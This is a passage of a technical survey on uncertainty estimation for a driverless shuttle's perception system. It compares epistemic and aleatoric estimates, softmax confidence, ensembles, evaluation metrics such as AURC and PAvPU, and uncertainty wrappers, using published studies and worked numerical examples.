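An overestimated distance makes the shuttle brake too late. Kendall and Gal ran the founding experiment on estimating the two uncertainties separately for distance predictions. They used dropout to estimate epistemic uncertainty and a learned noise output to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. They trained networks on a quarter, half and all of the 400 training images in Make3D, a set of outdoor photographs with laser-measured distances. They tested the networks on other Make3D images and on unrelated indoor scenes.

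| Training data | Test scenes | Root-mean-square error (m) | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | Outdoor | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half | Outdoor | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All | Outdoor | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| A quarter | Indoor | – | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All | Indoor | – | 0.461 | 4.87 |

As the definitions predict, the epistemic variance fell with more training data and was higher indoors, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. But the full-data network had a lower epistemic variance in unfamiliar indoor scenes (4.87) than the quarter-data network had in familiar outdoor ones (7.73). A warning threshold of 6 would flag the quarter-data network's familiar scenes but not the full-data network's unfamiliar ones, so engineers have to reset the threshold after every retraining.

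The estimates also look too small. For the full-data network outdoors, the two variances add up to 3.27. If they are in square metres, the combined standard deviation is 1.8 m, less than half the actual error of 3.87 m.

Kendall and Gal progressively removed the most uncertain pixels and measured how accuracy improved. The improvement was almost the same for networks that estimated only aleatoric uncertainty and networks that estimated only epistemic uncertainty. They suggest that when a network models only one kind, its estimate partly compensates for the missing one. Either estimate is therefore good enough for discarding unreliable pixels, but if a network has no epistemic estimate, a high value labelled aleatoric is weak evidence about the cause of the uncertainty.

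In the images, the aleatoric estimate was high for distant points, reflective surfaces and the edges of objects. Edges are difficult because a pixel there could belong to either of two things. If a pixel on a person's outline is equally likely to show the person at 12 m or a wall at 40 m, the mean depth is 26 m and the standard deviation is 14 m, although neither is at 26 m. The epistemic estimate was high for things that were rare in the training data, including people in one indoor scene. In the outdoor images, it was highest beyond 70 m, where Make3D has no labels. The averages in the table cover all pixels, so they are a poor guide to the uncertainty about a pedestrian at 20 m.

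To get one distance for that pedestrian, the software must combine many pixels. Suppose the person covers 25 by 85 pixels, or 2,125 in total, each with a standard deviation of 2 m. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 2/√2,125, or about 4 cm. If the network misjudges the distance of the whole person, every pixel is wrong by the same amount and the average still has a standard deviation of 2 m. The per-pixel variances are identical in both cases, so they don't show which case applies. With an ensemble, engineers can reduce this problem by averaging each member's distances over the person, then measuring how much those averages differ.

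In *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019) compared ensembles with dropout under a more relevant change of conditions. They trained networks only on computer-generated street scenes and tested them on real ones. For depth, each network received a camera image with scattered lidar measurements and had to estimate depth at the remaining pixels. They scored both calibration and ranking (whether the most uncertain pixels had the largest errors), because halving every predicted standard deviation would make a calibrated network overconfident without changing its ranking.

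Ensembles ranked the pixels better than dropout throughout. Their calibration also improved as members were added, whereas dropout's got worse with more passes. Adding an epistemic estimate can therefore make the total uncertainty less accurate. The choice of layers may explain some of the gap, because Gustafsson and colleagues used dropout in parts of the encoder and decoder rather than where Rodríguez-Puigvert and colleagues found it worked best. Even with that best placement, dropout had worse uncertainty scores than ensembles on synthetic indoor scenes, although its depth errors were smaller.

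### Segmentation

The most dangerous segmentation error is labelling a person as road, because the planner may then treat that space as free. As in depth estimation, the aleatoric estimate is high at the edges of objects and far from the camera. The epistemic estimate is often high inside objects that are hard for the network to classify. In one street scene from Kendall and Gal, the network failed to label a footpath, and only the epistemic estimate rose there.

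Their averages for segmentation are less clear-cut than those for depth. When they tested a network trained on street scenes on indoor scenes, its epistemic estimate rose almost ninefold, but its aleatoric estimate also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. This conflicts with their conclusion that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase in unfamiliar situations. A planner that treats a high aleatoric estimate as a sign of poor visibility could therefore misread an unfamiliar scene. Training on four times as many street images did not lower the epistemic estimate indoors, which went from 0.0109 to 0.0118. The blue lamps on Route B pose the same problem.

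Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, proposed metrics for checking whether uncertainty coincides with errors. They divided real street images into patches of 4 × 4 pixels. A patch counted as accurate if more than half of its pixels had the right class, and as uncertain if its average uncertainty was above the average for the test images. The three metrics are:

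- the share of certain patches that are accurate;
- the share of inaccurate patches that are uncertain;
- PAvPU (patch accuracy versus patch uncertainty), the share of all patches that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain.

The published rates are enough to calculate the approximate counts for every 1,000 patches:

| Uncertainty measure | Wrong and flagged | Wrong, not flagged | Right but flagged | Right, not flagged | PAvPU |
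|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, entropy | 70 | 29 | 315 | 586 | 66% |
| Dropout, total entropy | 81 | 9 | 205 | 705 | 79% |
| Dropout, epistemic part | 60 | 30 | 144 | 766 | 83% |

Total entropy flagged 90% of the wrong patches and the epistemic part flagged 67%, but the epistemic part has the higher PAvPU because it raised fewer false alarms. Part of the gap in detected errors comes from the thresholds, which were separate for each measure and led the epistemic part to flag only 204 patches, against 286 for total entropy. A lower threshold for the epistemic part would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

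PAvPU is a poor summary for hazard analysis. About 91% of the dropout network's patches were right, so the network would score about 91% even if it never reported any uncertainty. *Segmentation Re-thinking Uncertainty Estimation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) criticises PAvPU for this dependence on accuracy and for neglecting rare classes, and proposes a version that removes the effect of accuracy. People cover few pixels in a street scene, so an analyst should also calculate, for people alone, the share of wrong patches that are flagged as uncertain.

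Gustafsson and colleagues repeated their comparison on segmentation, again training on synthetic street scenes and testing on real ones. This time, ranking and calibration improved as ensembles gained members and as dropout used more passes, generally faster for ensembles. Large ensembles were slightly underconfident, while dropout remained somewhat overconfident. The scores are for total uncertainty, so they do not test how well the methods separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

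### How an image average hides a pedestrian

Some decisions, such as whether the shuttle has left its operational design domain, need a single uncertainty value for the whole image. This value is usually the average over all pixels.

Suppose the shuttle's camera produces images of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, or about 2.07 million. The pedestrian's 2,125 pixels are 0.1% of the image. Each has an uncertainty of 0.9 bits, and every other pixel has 0.05 bits.

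| Summary of the image | Without the pedestrian | With the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all pixels | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Average over the most uncertain 1% of pixels | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Highest average in any 400 × 400 window | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Highest average in any 100 × 100 window | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The pedestrian raises the image average by less than 2%. Light rain that raised every pixel from 0.05 to 0.06 bits would raise the average more than ten times as much. Averaging over a small window works much better, but real backgrounds are not uniform. If the leaves of a tree produce a window with an average of 0.3 bits, the maximum window average is 0.3 bits with or without the pedestrian.

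*Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) compared such summaries on ten tests with familiar and unfamiliar images, eight of them medical or microscopic. In six tests, the plain average was close to chance at recognising the unfamiliar images. It did well in the only street-scene test, where the change from video-game streets to real ones raised the total uncertainty. A person in a carnival costume would change only a small part of the image, so this result gives little reason to expect the plain average to work for the shuttle.

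No summary was best in every test. Averages calculated separately for each predicted class and then combined were among the most reliable for recognising unfamiliar images. They keep a large background from outweighing a small object, but the software groups pixels by the class the network predicted. If the network labels the pedestrian as road, the 2,125 uncertain pixels are averaged with several hundred thousand road pixels and barely change the result. Guarino and colleagues also propose a method that learns which combinations of summaries are normal and flags unusual ones. It performed well across most tests but needs a large, representative set of familiar images.

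The planner can decide whether to brake from the highest local uncertainty value in the strip of road that the shuttle is about to cover. This excludes areas such as the trees, which a figure for the whole image would include.

### Detection

A detector can have low uncertainty about an object's class and high uncertainty about its position, or the reverse. Suppose it reports a pedestrian at 18 m with 99% confidence in the class, but with a standard deviation of 3 m for the distance. If the distance errors are normally distributed, the person has a 14% chance of being inside the shuttle's 14.7 m stopping distance. If the detector instead gives 55% for "pedestrian" and 45% for "cyclist" at the same distance, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, that chance is practically zero and the planner would brake for either class. Combining the class and position uncertainty into one figure could make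 the second case look worse than the first.

Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer (2018), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, estimated both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty for a lidar vehicle detector trained on 29 recorded drives and tested on six others. They used forty forward passes with dropout to estimate epistemic uncertainty in the class and the corners of the bounding box. They used a learned noise output to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, but only for the corners.

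The epistemic estimates were lower for boxes that overlapped more with the true ones. They were often high for vans and trucks, which were rare in the training data, and for detections of objects that did not exist. The aleatoric estimate was barely related to box accuracy. It rose with distance (a correlation of 0.54, against −0.03 for the epistemic estimate), because fewer laser points return from a distant car. It was also higher for the hidden corners of a vehicle than for the corners facing the sensor. This pattern fits the distinction between uncertainty from limited training data and uncertainty from noisy or incomplete observations. The full method processed only 0.3 frames per second on the hardware of the time, so the shuttle would travel 27 m between frames.

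These results cover only objects that the detector found. The detector works in two stages, and a vehicle can go missing in either:

1. The first stage proposes regions that may contain a vehicle. If it proposes no region around a vehicle, the second stage never runs there, so nothing calculates an uncertainty.
2. The second stage calculates a class probability, a box and their uncertainties for each region. If the probability is 0.5 or less, the region does not count as a detection, so its uncertainty goes no further.

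Engineers can recover objects lost in the second stage by passing low-scoring regions to the planner, though this causes more false alarms. The method does not work for objects lost in the first stage, because the detector produces no value for them.

Uncertainty estimates can also look better than they are when the evaluation leaves out missed objects. Suppose 100 pedestrians cross in front of the shuttle. The detector finds 90, places the box badly for nine of them and reports high uncertainty for eight of those nine. It flags 89% of its errors if only the badly placed boxes count as errors, but eight out of 19, or 42%, if the ten missed pedestrians count too.

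Depth and segmentation networks output a value for every pixel, whether or not a detector found anything there. If the depth map contains an upright shape 12 m ahead and the detector has no box there, the disagreement is a warning. This check fails if the other network also misses the object, for example because both were trained on the same images.

### Near-zero correlation in a tracking study

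Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, report what looks like an almost perfect separation. The correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was 0.048 over 21,324 detections in pedestrian videos used to test systems that track people from frame to frame.

The correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates is low partly by design. The epistemic estimate is a weighted sum of three scores, and the researchers chose the weights to reduce this correlation. With equal weights, the mean absolute correlation across detectors and datasets was still low, at 0.23, compared with 0.047 after tuning.

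The names of the two estimates are questionable, though. Kumar and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance from the average features as their aleatoric estimate, but such distances usually serve as epistemic estimates. In their data, the aleatoric estimate rose as the boxes got worse and the epistemic estimate hardly changed. Feng and colleagues found the opposite. The swapped labels may not fully explain this difference, because the sensors, scenes and methods also differ. An analyst cannot assume that a rule such as "high epistemic uncertainty means a bad box" holds from one detector to another.

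Separating the two estimates helped a controller decide when to switch to a larger network. It switched mainly when the epistemic estimate was high, since more computing power cannot restore detail that the image lacks. This controller used 58% less computation than always running the largest network, while one based on total uncertainty used 45% less. Average box quality changed by only 0.4%. This is good evidence that the two estimates can help allocate computing power, but the experiments scored only detected people, so they do not show how many people the smaller networks missed.

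### What the data leave untested

The real street images and lidar recordings in these experiments come mostly from daytime drives in fair weather, so they contain little of the fog, heavy rain and glare that the shuttle's worksheet covers. The tests of unfamiliar conditions also tend to change the whole scene, from outdoors to indoors or from synthetic images to real ones. The worksheet's costume row concerns a single unfamiliar object in an otherwise ordinary street, which a method could miss even if it passed all of those tests.

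Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, equipped a real driverless racing car with a classifier that predicts whether the track ahead is straight or turns, and how sharply. The car slows down when the classifier is uncertain. The researchers kept 268 difficult camera images of fallen cones, randomly placed cones and confusing junctions out of training. Their preferred network, which can assign belief to a set of classes, was clearly more uncertain on these images than on ordinary ones. It was also more accurate than a standard network on the ordinary test images (76% against 68%).

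The experiment supports slowing down when total uncertainty is high, but it does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Its 1,187 images come from cone-marked tracks, with no pedestrians to detect. The shuttle's engineers would have to stage their own encounters on the actual route, with people in unfamiliar clothing, in clear weather and in fog, and count every missed person as an error without a warning. Even if 30 such encounters all produced a warning, the true rate of missing warnings could still be almost 10% (the 95% upper confidence bound, assuming the encounters were independent).

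## Choosing a signal for hazardous errors: epistemic uncertainty or softmax confidence

The shuttle's planner needs a rule such as "slow to 4 m/s when the warning signal passes a threshold". The signal could be an epistemic estimate, total entropy, a distance in feature space or softmax confidence, which needs no extra computation because the detector already outputs it. Any of these signals is useful only if it flags the errors that could hurt someone without slowing the shuttle for everything else.

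### The risk-coverage curve

A threshold on any signal divides outputs into those the planner accepts and those that make it act cautiously. Coverage (not to be confused with diagnostic coverage) is the share of outputs accepted, and risk is the error rate among those. In the earlier count of 10,000 objects, a threshold of 80% confidence gave a coverage of 93.2% and a risk of 0.21%. Raising the threshold to 95% reduced coverage to 85.1% and risk to 0.09%. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold. The area under it, or AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

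Suppose the detector reports ten objects and gets two wrong. When the engineers rank the objects from most to least confident, the errors come eighth and tenth with signal A, and second and tenth with signal B.

| Objects accepted | Coverage | Risk with signal A | Risk with signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30% | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 40% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 0.20 |
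| 6 | 60% | 0 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 70% | 0 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Averaging each column gives an AURC of 0.044 for A and 0.203 for B. Much of the gap comes from the top of the table, where B's confident error is one of the two accepted outputs. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) rejects AURC for comparing methods and proposes a different area, which divides the accepted errors by the total number of outputs, here ten. By that measure, A scores 0.04 and B scores 0.10.

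Neither area matches the operator's problem very well. A and B have the same risk at 80% coverage and above. Any lower coverage would be impractical for a bus service, so the operator would have no reason to prefer A.

AURC also depends on both the quality of the signal and the accuracy of the detector. Suppose an ensemble corrects the error in tenth place and changes nothing else. With signal A, the AURC improves from 0.044 to 0.034. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random correct output gets more confidence than a random error, falls from 94% to 78%, because the remaining error is the one that was harder to catch. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, prefer the AUROC because it does not give a signal a better score just because the model is more accurate. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect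 on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, prefer AURC because the user cares how many errors get through, whether the system prevents them or catches them. Each measure suits a different question, so an analyst should report both.

### Unfamiliar inputs and errors

*Courtroom Analogy* (2026) follows a common division of labour, using aleatoric scores to detect misclassified inputs and epistemic scores to detect unfamiliar ones. For the shuttle, these tasks overlap in only one cell:

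| | Correct output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A pedestrian at noon | A pedestrian in fog, reported as a post |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A pedestrian in the first snow of winter | A person in a carnival costume, reported as background |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs flags the bottom row, whereas a perfect detector of errors flags the right-hand column. The detector of unfamiliar inputs would slow the shuttle for every pedestrian in the snow but let it drive on in the fog. Jaeger and colleagues object that much research on out-of-distribution inputs is presented as a way to catch a classifier's errors but tests only whether the method finds unfamiliar images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) goes further and argues that the standard methods do not address whether an input is out of distribution.

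One response is to use two scores, each with its own threshold. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept an output only if one score indicates that the input is familiar and the other indicates that the prediction is reliable. This helped when the new images were very different from the training images, such as handwritten digits for a network trained on photographs. It helped little when the new images were similar to the training images, and a person in an unusual coat is much closer to that case.

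### Why softmax ought to fail

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) makes the theoretical case against softmax confidence. A ReLU is a common network unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of these units is piecewise linear, so far enough out in any direction it behaves like a single linear function, and the gap between its class scores almost always keeps growing. If the gap between "post" and "pedestrian" grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, confidence in "post" rises from 73% at 2 units to 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20, even though the input is becoming less familiar. An ensemble may do better, because its members can extrapolate differently and disagree.

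Camera images cannot move that far, since every pixel has a minimum and a maximum value. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) found that softmax confidence scored between 75% and 99% at recognising unfamiliar images, depending on the dataset and network, even though it is not designed to capture epistemic uncertainty. The paper attributes this to deep networks' implicit biases on complex tasks. These biases tend to lower confidence outside the training data.

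Softmax confidence can still look alarming in individual cases, but a warning signal needs only the right order and a well-placed threshold. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows two photographs to which a network gave confidences of 1.0 and 0.998. The network classified the first correctly and ranked the true class of the second 27th. The energy, a score based on the raw class scores, separated the two much more clearly, at 32.5 against 14.1, but softmax also put them in the right order.

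Rounding can erase the order of softmax confidences. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, score gaps of 18 and 25 both produce a confidence of exactly 1. Jaeger and colleagues raised one network's AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9% by calculating the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic. If a new score beats a 32-bit softmax baseline, the improvement may come only from rounding error in the baseline.

### The 2022 benchmarks

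Jaeger and colleagues compared thirteen scores on six image collections: wildlife photographs from camera traps, tissue slides, house numbers and three sets of everyday photographs. They tested each score on familiar images and under several kinds of shift, including unfamiliar sub-classes of known classes, fifteen kinds of image damage at five strengths, and new classes. The scores included softmax confidence, entropy, several dropout estimates from 50 passes, three methods that train a separate confidence output, and the Mahalanobis distance.

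No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across the range of tests. These scores are AURC multiplied by 1,000, for networks trained on a set of photographs with 100 classes. The first three come from convolutional networks and the last two from transformers, so comparisons are fair only within each group.

| Test images | Softmax | Dropout, averaged softmax | Dropout, mutual information | Transformer, softmax | Transformer, Mahalanobis |
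|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 70 | 67 | 77 | 14 | 21 |
| Unfamiliar sub-classes | 230 | 217 | 221 | 70 | 158 |
| Damaged images | 289 | 269 | 282 | 69 | 83 |
| New classes, similar photographs | 312 | 311 | 313 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes, other photographs | 321 | 318 | 302 | 255 | 222 |
| New classes, house numbers | 533 | 546 | 535 | 456 | 470 |

The two dropout columns use the same 50 passes, so comparing them shows what the epistemic part adds. Mutual information was better than averaged softmax on two of the three tests with new classes and worse on everything else. The Mahalanobis distance also helped on two of those three tests, but it did worst on unfamiliar sub-classes, where its area was more than twice as large. A pedestrian in a carnival costume would belong to an unfamiliar sub-class of "pedestrian".

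Jaeger and colleagues also checked whether each estimate did best where it should in theory. As expected, the aleatoric part of the dropout entropy was generally better than the epistemic part on familiar images, but the epistemic part did not do better when conditions changed.

Bernhardt and colleagues reached the same conclusion on familiar medical images. They tested nine scores, including ensembles, dropout, last-layer Laplace and feature distances, on six datasets that ranged from tissue samples to breast ultrasound. To keep the comparison fair, they trained all models with dropout and switched it on at test time only for the dropout score. No score consistently beat softmax, even when they repeated most of the comparison with two other network designs. But softmax was still far from good enough, because every score missed a large share of the errors on most datasets, even with a false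 alarm for one correct output in five.

In a simulation of overconfidence, squeezing a well-calibrated model's confidences into the range from 0.9 to 1 raised its calibration error from 0.02 to 0.45 but left its AUROC at 0.82.

On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues later found most methods within 0.014 of the baseline at predicting correctness, although evidential methods did better.

### Newer tests

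Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a score newer than these benchmarks, based on whether a network's answer changes when the image is changed slightly. They used six mild changes, such as a 2° rotation, a little blur and slightly more brightness, and combined the stability of the label and of the confidence into one score. On unmodified images, its AUROC was 0.819 for one group of networks, compared with 0.876 for softmax confidence. It also took 8 to 15 times as long.

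Their explanation starts from the margin, the gap between the two highest class scores. If a change to the image moves the class scores by a vector Δ, the label can flip only if

margin ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖.

Suppose the detector scores "post" at 6 and "pedestrian" at 2, a margin of 4. Lowering the "post" score by 1 and raising the "pedestrian" score by 1 is a change of length 1.41, so the right-hand side is 2, below the margin, and the label stays the same. A flip therefore depends on the margin, which the detector already provides, and on how far the scores move. The movement adds information only if the scores move further for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same margin. Kalita and Singh found that the movement separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above chance.

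Perturbation did help where something had distorted the confidence itself. On noisy images, checking whether the answer stayed the same after a slight blur gave an AUROC of 0.878, against 0.753 for the margin. When an attacker had altered the images to fool the network, the combined score detected them with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.37 for softmax. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, but few of those attacks still changed the network's answer. The benefit under noise also depended on labelled examples of noisy images. When Kalita and Singh fitted a combined score to other kinds of damage and tested it on noise, the gain was 0.002. The shuttle's engineers could use perturbation for a known fault, such as sensor noise at night, but not as a general defence against unknown faults.

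One score based on altered images beat softmax confidence on ordinary photographs, by 0.939 to 0.920. It averages the predictions over several versions of the image instead of measuring how much they differ.

The energy score did worse than softmax in the same experiments, with an AUROC of 0.784 against 0.876. Kalita and Singh attribute this to how they trained those networks, which left the scale of the class scores arbitrary.

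Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays at one hospital and tested them there and at two external sites, with 303,768 decisions per network. The distance between the network's score and its decision threshold was the best single signal of a false finding in five of six combinations of network and site. Saliency maps, which show the image regions that influenced the network's output, never raised the AUROC by more than about 0.01. Even the best signal was weak, with an AUROC of at most 0.685.

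The networks could still rank patients, but the decision thresholds did not transfer. With the old threshold, the share of fluid-filled lungs that one network detected fell from 42% to under 1% at one external site. For the shuttle, a threshold set on Route A could be badly wrong on Route B even if the signal ranks objects equally well on both.

*ShiftGuard* (2026) also found confidence at least as good as feature distance, but from one training run on one set of small photographs.

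### Where epistemic scores help

Ensemble disagreement has performed better in medical image segmentation. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found that the overlap between the regions drawn by different ensemble members consistently predicted failures better than the other methods. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) reports competitive results with distances from a labelled reference set, which do not require an ensemble. Softmax confidence may have less of an advantage in segmentation because the values for many pixels have to be summarised in one figure.

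Epistemic scores can also help when some classes matter more than others. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, split mutual information into approximate contributions from each class:

Cₖ = Var(pₖ) / (2μₖ),

where μₖ is the average probability of class k over the sampled networks and Var(pₖ) is the variance of that probability. Suppose the sampled probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.07, a variance of 0.0049. If the average probability is 50%, the contribution is 0.0049. If the average is 5%, it is 0.049. The same disagreement therefore counts ten times as much for the less likely class, which in a safety problem is often the class to worry about.

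They applied this to 39,970 photographs of the retina, graded by how far diabetes had damaged it. Patients in the two most severe of the four grades needed treatment. The system referred the patients whose grades were most uncertain to a doctor, and they measured what share of the severe cases it kept and graded as safe. The areas listed below are averages of that share over all levels of coverage, for three ways of sampling networks. A dash marks a figure missing from the main results.

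| Score | Missed at 80% coverage | Area, variational network | Area, dropout | Area, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 43.9% | 0.639 | – | – |
| Mutual information | 33.9% | 0.436 | 0.425 | – |
| Largest Cₖ of a severe grade | 30.2% | 0.285 | 0.419 | 0.390 |
| Safe–severe confusion | 33.5% | 0.416 | 0.197 | 0.223 |

The last score rises when probability shifts between a safe grade and a severe one from one sampled network to the next. It was by far the best score with dropout and with an ensemble, but not with the variational network, whose weights are drawn from a learned normal distribution. A team can therefore choose a score from a published table only if it samples its networks the same way.

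This is the best evidence here for an epistemic warning signal, but none of the ten scores compared was simply the predicted probability of a severe grade. Part of the gain may therefore come from focusing the score on the dangerous classes. This focus cannot explain all of the gain, because the plain variance of the severe grades did no better than entropy. For the shuttle, the equivalent simple signal is the probability of "pedestrian" whenever the detector reports something else, and the engineers should test it before they build an ensemble.

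Disagreement between models can also reveal confident errors in language models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, used five small models from different developers. They asked each question several times and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. If one model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other, its aleatoric uncertainty is 0.05. If their average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.40, the total uncertainty is 0.60, and the epistemic part is the difference, 0.55. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic uncertainty than right ones.

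Over all answers, the epistemic part alone often did worse than the aleatoric part. On one set of ambiguous questions, the AURC was 0.325 for the aleatoric part, 0.456 for the epistemic part and 0.278 for the total. The total had the lowest AURC on all ten tasks. Disagreement is therefore most useful when added to a confidence score. It says little about error when many different answers are correct, as in summarising, and it disappears when the models make the same error. For the shuttle, shared errors would be the main problem, so a second supplier's detector would match this experiment more closely than five copies of the first.

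### When some errors are worse than others

Apart from the retinal study, these comparisons count every error equally. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), which covers questions about medical images, weighted errors 1, 3 or 9 according to potential harm. The weighting hardly changed the ranking of the scores, but on one dataset, with the weighted error rate limited to 20%, it roughly halved the share of questions the system could handle. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) found that withholding low-confidence predictions generally reduced the weighted cost of errors on all five of its datasets, so softmax remains a reasonable baseline when costs differ.

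The ranking can still reverse if a signal misses one particular kind of error. Suppose the shuttle's detector makes ten errors in 1,000 objects, and signals C and D each raise 50 warnings:

| Error | Number | Severity weight | Caught by C | Caught by D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post reported as a pedestrian | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Pedestrian at 40 m reported as a post | 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Pedestrian at 15 m reported as a post | 2 | 100 | 0 | 2 |
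| **Errors caught** | | | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| **Weighted cost of missed errors** | | | 200 | 14 |

C catches more errors, but the two it misses are the ones that could kill someone. The team does not have to agree on the weight of 100 to prefer D. With the other weights fixed, D is better whenever a missed pedestrian at 15 m weighs more than 7, and a miss at 15 m should certainly weigh more than a miss at 40 m.

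Both signals raise the same number of warnings, as the comparison requires. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) reduced the cost of missed events from 313 to 82 by weighting them according to speed, obstacles and sensor state. Most of the improvement came from warning more often. At equal false-alarm rates, the new method caught 98.6% of severe events and the old one 98.4%.

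### Comparing signals on one's own hazards

The shuttle's engineers can compare candidate signals as follows:

1. Take the hazardous errors from the worksheet, such as "pedestrian within 20 m reported as background", and give each a severity weight. Try several sets of weights to see whether the choice of signal depends on them.
2. Record test drives with enough examples of each error, staging the rare ones, and count unreported pedestrians as errors without a warning.
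3. Calculate two baselines in 64-bit arithmetic: softmax confidence, and the probability of "pedestrian" when the detector reports something else.
4. Compare each candidate with softmax confidence from the same network or ensemble. Report accuracy separately, and include a single larger network that needs as much computing time as the candidate.
5. Use separate drives to set the thresholds, so that every signal raises the same number of false alarms per hour. The operator decides how many are tolerable.
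6. Compare the weighted cost of the errors that each signal misses, separately for fog, dusk and other conditions on the worksheet. Estimate the margin of error by resampling whole drives, not single frames.
7. Combine each candidate with softmax confidence, and test the combination in a condition that played no part in fitting it. In the X-ray study, a combination from the first hospital made one network's warnings worse in Vietnam, because the link between the maps and correct answers had reversed.
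8. Repeat the comparison after retraining, and check the thresholds again on every new route.

If a candidate signal's advantage over softmax is within the margin of error, the engineers should keep softmax and use the computing time for a more accurate detector. If the candidate catches a hazardous error that softmax misses, such as a person in a costume reported as background with 97% confidence, it can be worth adding for that error alone, even if its AURC is worse.

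## Bounding the probability of error at run time with uncertainty wrappers

A warning signal ranks the detector's outputs, but a safety requirement may set a numerical limit, such as "at most a 1% chance that this output is wrong". Softmax confidence looks like a probability but comes with no statistical guarantee. In *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, Kläs and Sembach (2019) proposed the uncertainty wrapper, a layer around an existing model that attaches an upper bound on the probability of error to each output. Their colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, have since extended it. The wrapper doesn't need access to the model's internals, so the shuttle's engineers could put one around a detector bought from a supplier.

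### Model fit, input quality and scope compliance

The wrapper relies on a classification of uncertainty by where it enters. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI* (Kläs, 2018) describes three sources. Model fit covers the errors a model makes even with good inputs. Input quality covers the additional errors caused by poor inputs, such as dark or blurred images. Scope compliance is the probability that the current input comes from the conditions for which the engineers established the error rate. For example, a model tested on German traffic signs has low scope compliance on a US road.

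None of the three corresponds to aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty alone:

| Source | Aleatoric part for the shuttle | Epistemic part for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Model fit | Distant people and posts that look identical even in clear air | Too few training images, or too simple a network |
| Input quality | Detail that rain hides from the camera | Too few rainy images in training |
| Scope compliance | Any extra noise in the new conditions | The meaning of the blue lamps on Route B |

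Kläs counts irreducible error as part of model fit, along with errors that more data or a more complex model would reduce. Engineers therefore cannot tell from a high error rate in rain whether to buy a sensor or collect more images. The advantage of the classification is that they can measure each source of uncertainty, by testing on clean images, reading a rain sensor and checking the vehicle's location.

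Kläs also gives a reason to estimate uncertainty outside the model. Knowing that an image has low resolution helps predict whether a network will be wrong about it, but training tends to discard that information because it does not help the network recognise the object in the image.

### Building the wrapper

For the shuttle, the construction would go like this:

1. **Define the error.** A bound has a meaning only for a stated failure, such as "pedestrian within 20 m reported as something else".
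2. **Choose quality factors.** These are conditions that affect the error rate and that the vehicle can measure, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. The HAZOP worksheet is a good source of candidates. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, use hazard analysis and fault trees in this way to select the conditions for a run-time estimate in automated valet parking.
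3. **Grow a decision tree.** An algorithm looks for the question that best separates correct outputs from wrong ones, such as "is there more than 2 mm of rain per hour?", and splits the cases accordingly. It repeats this within each group. The final groups, or leaves, contain situations with similar error rates.
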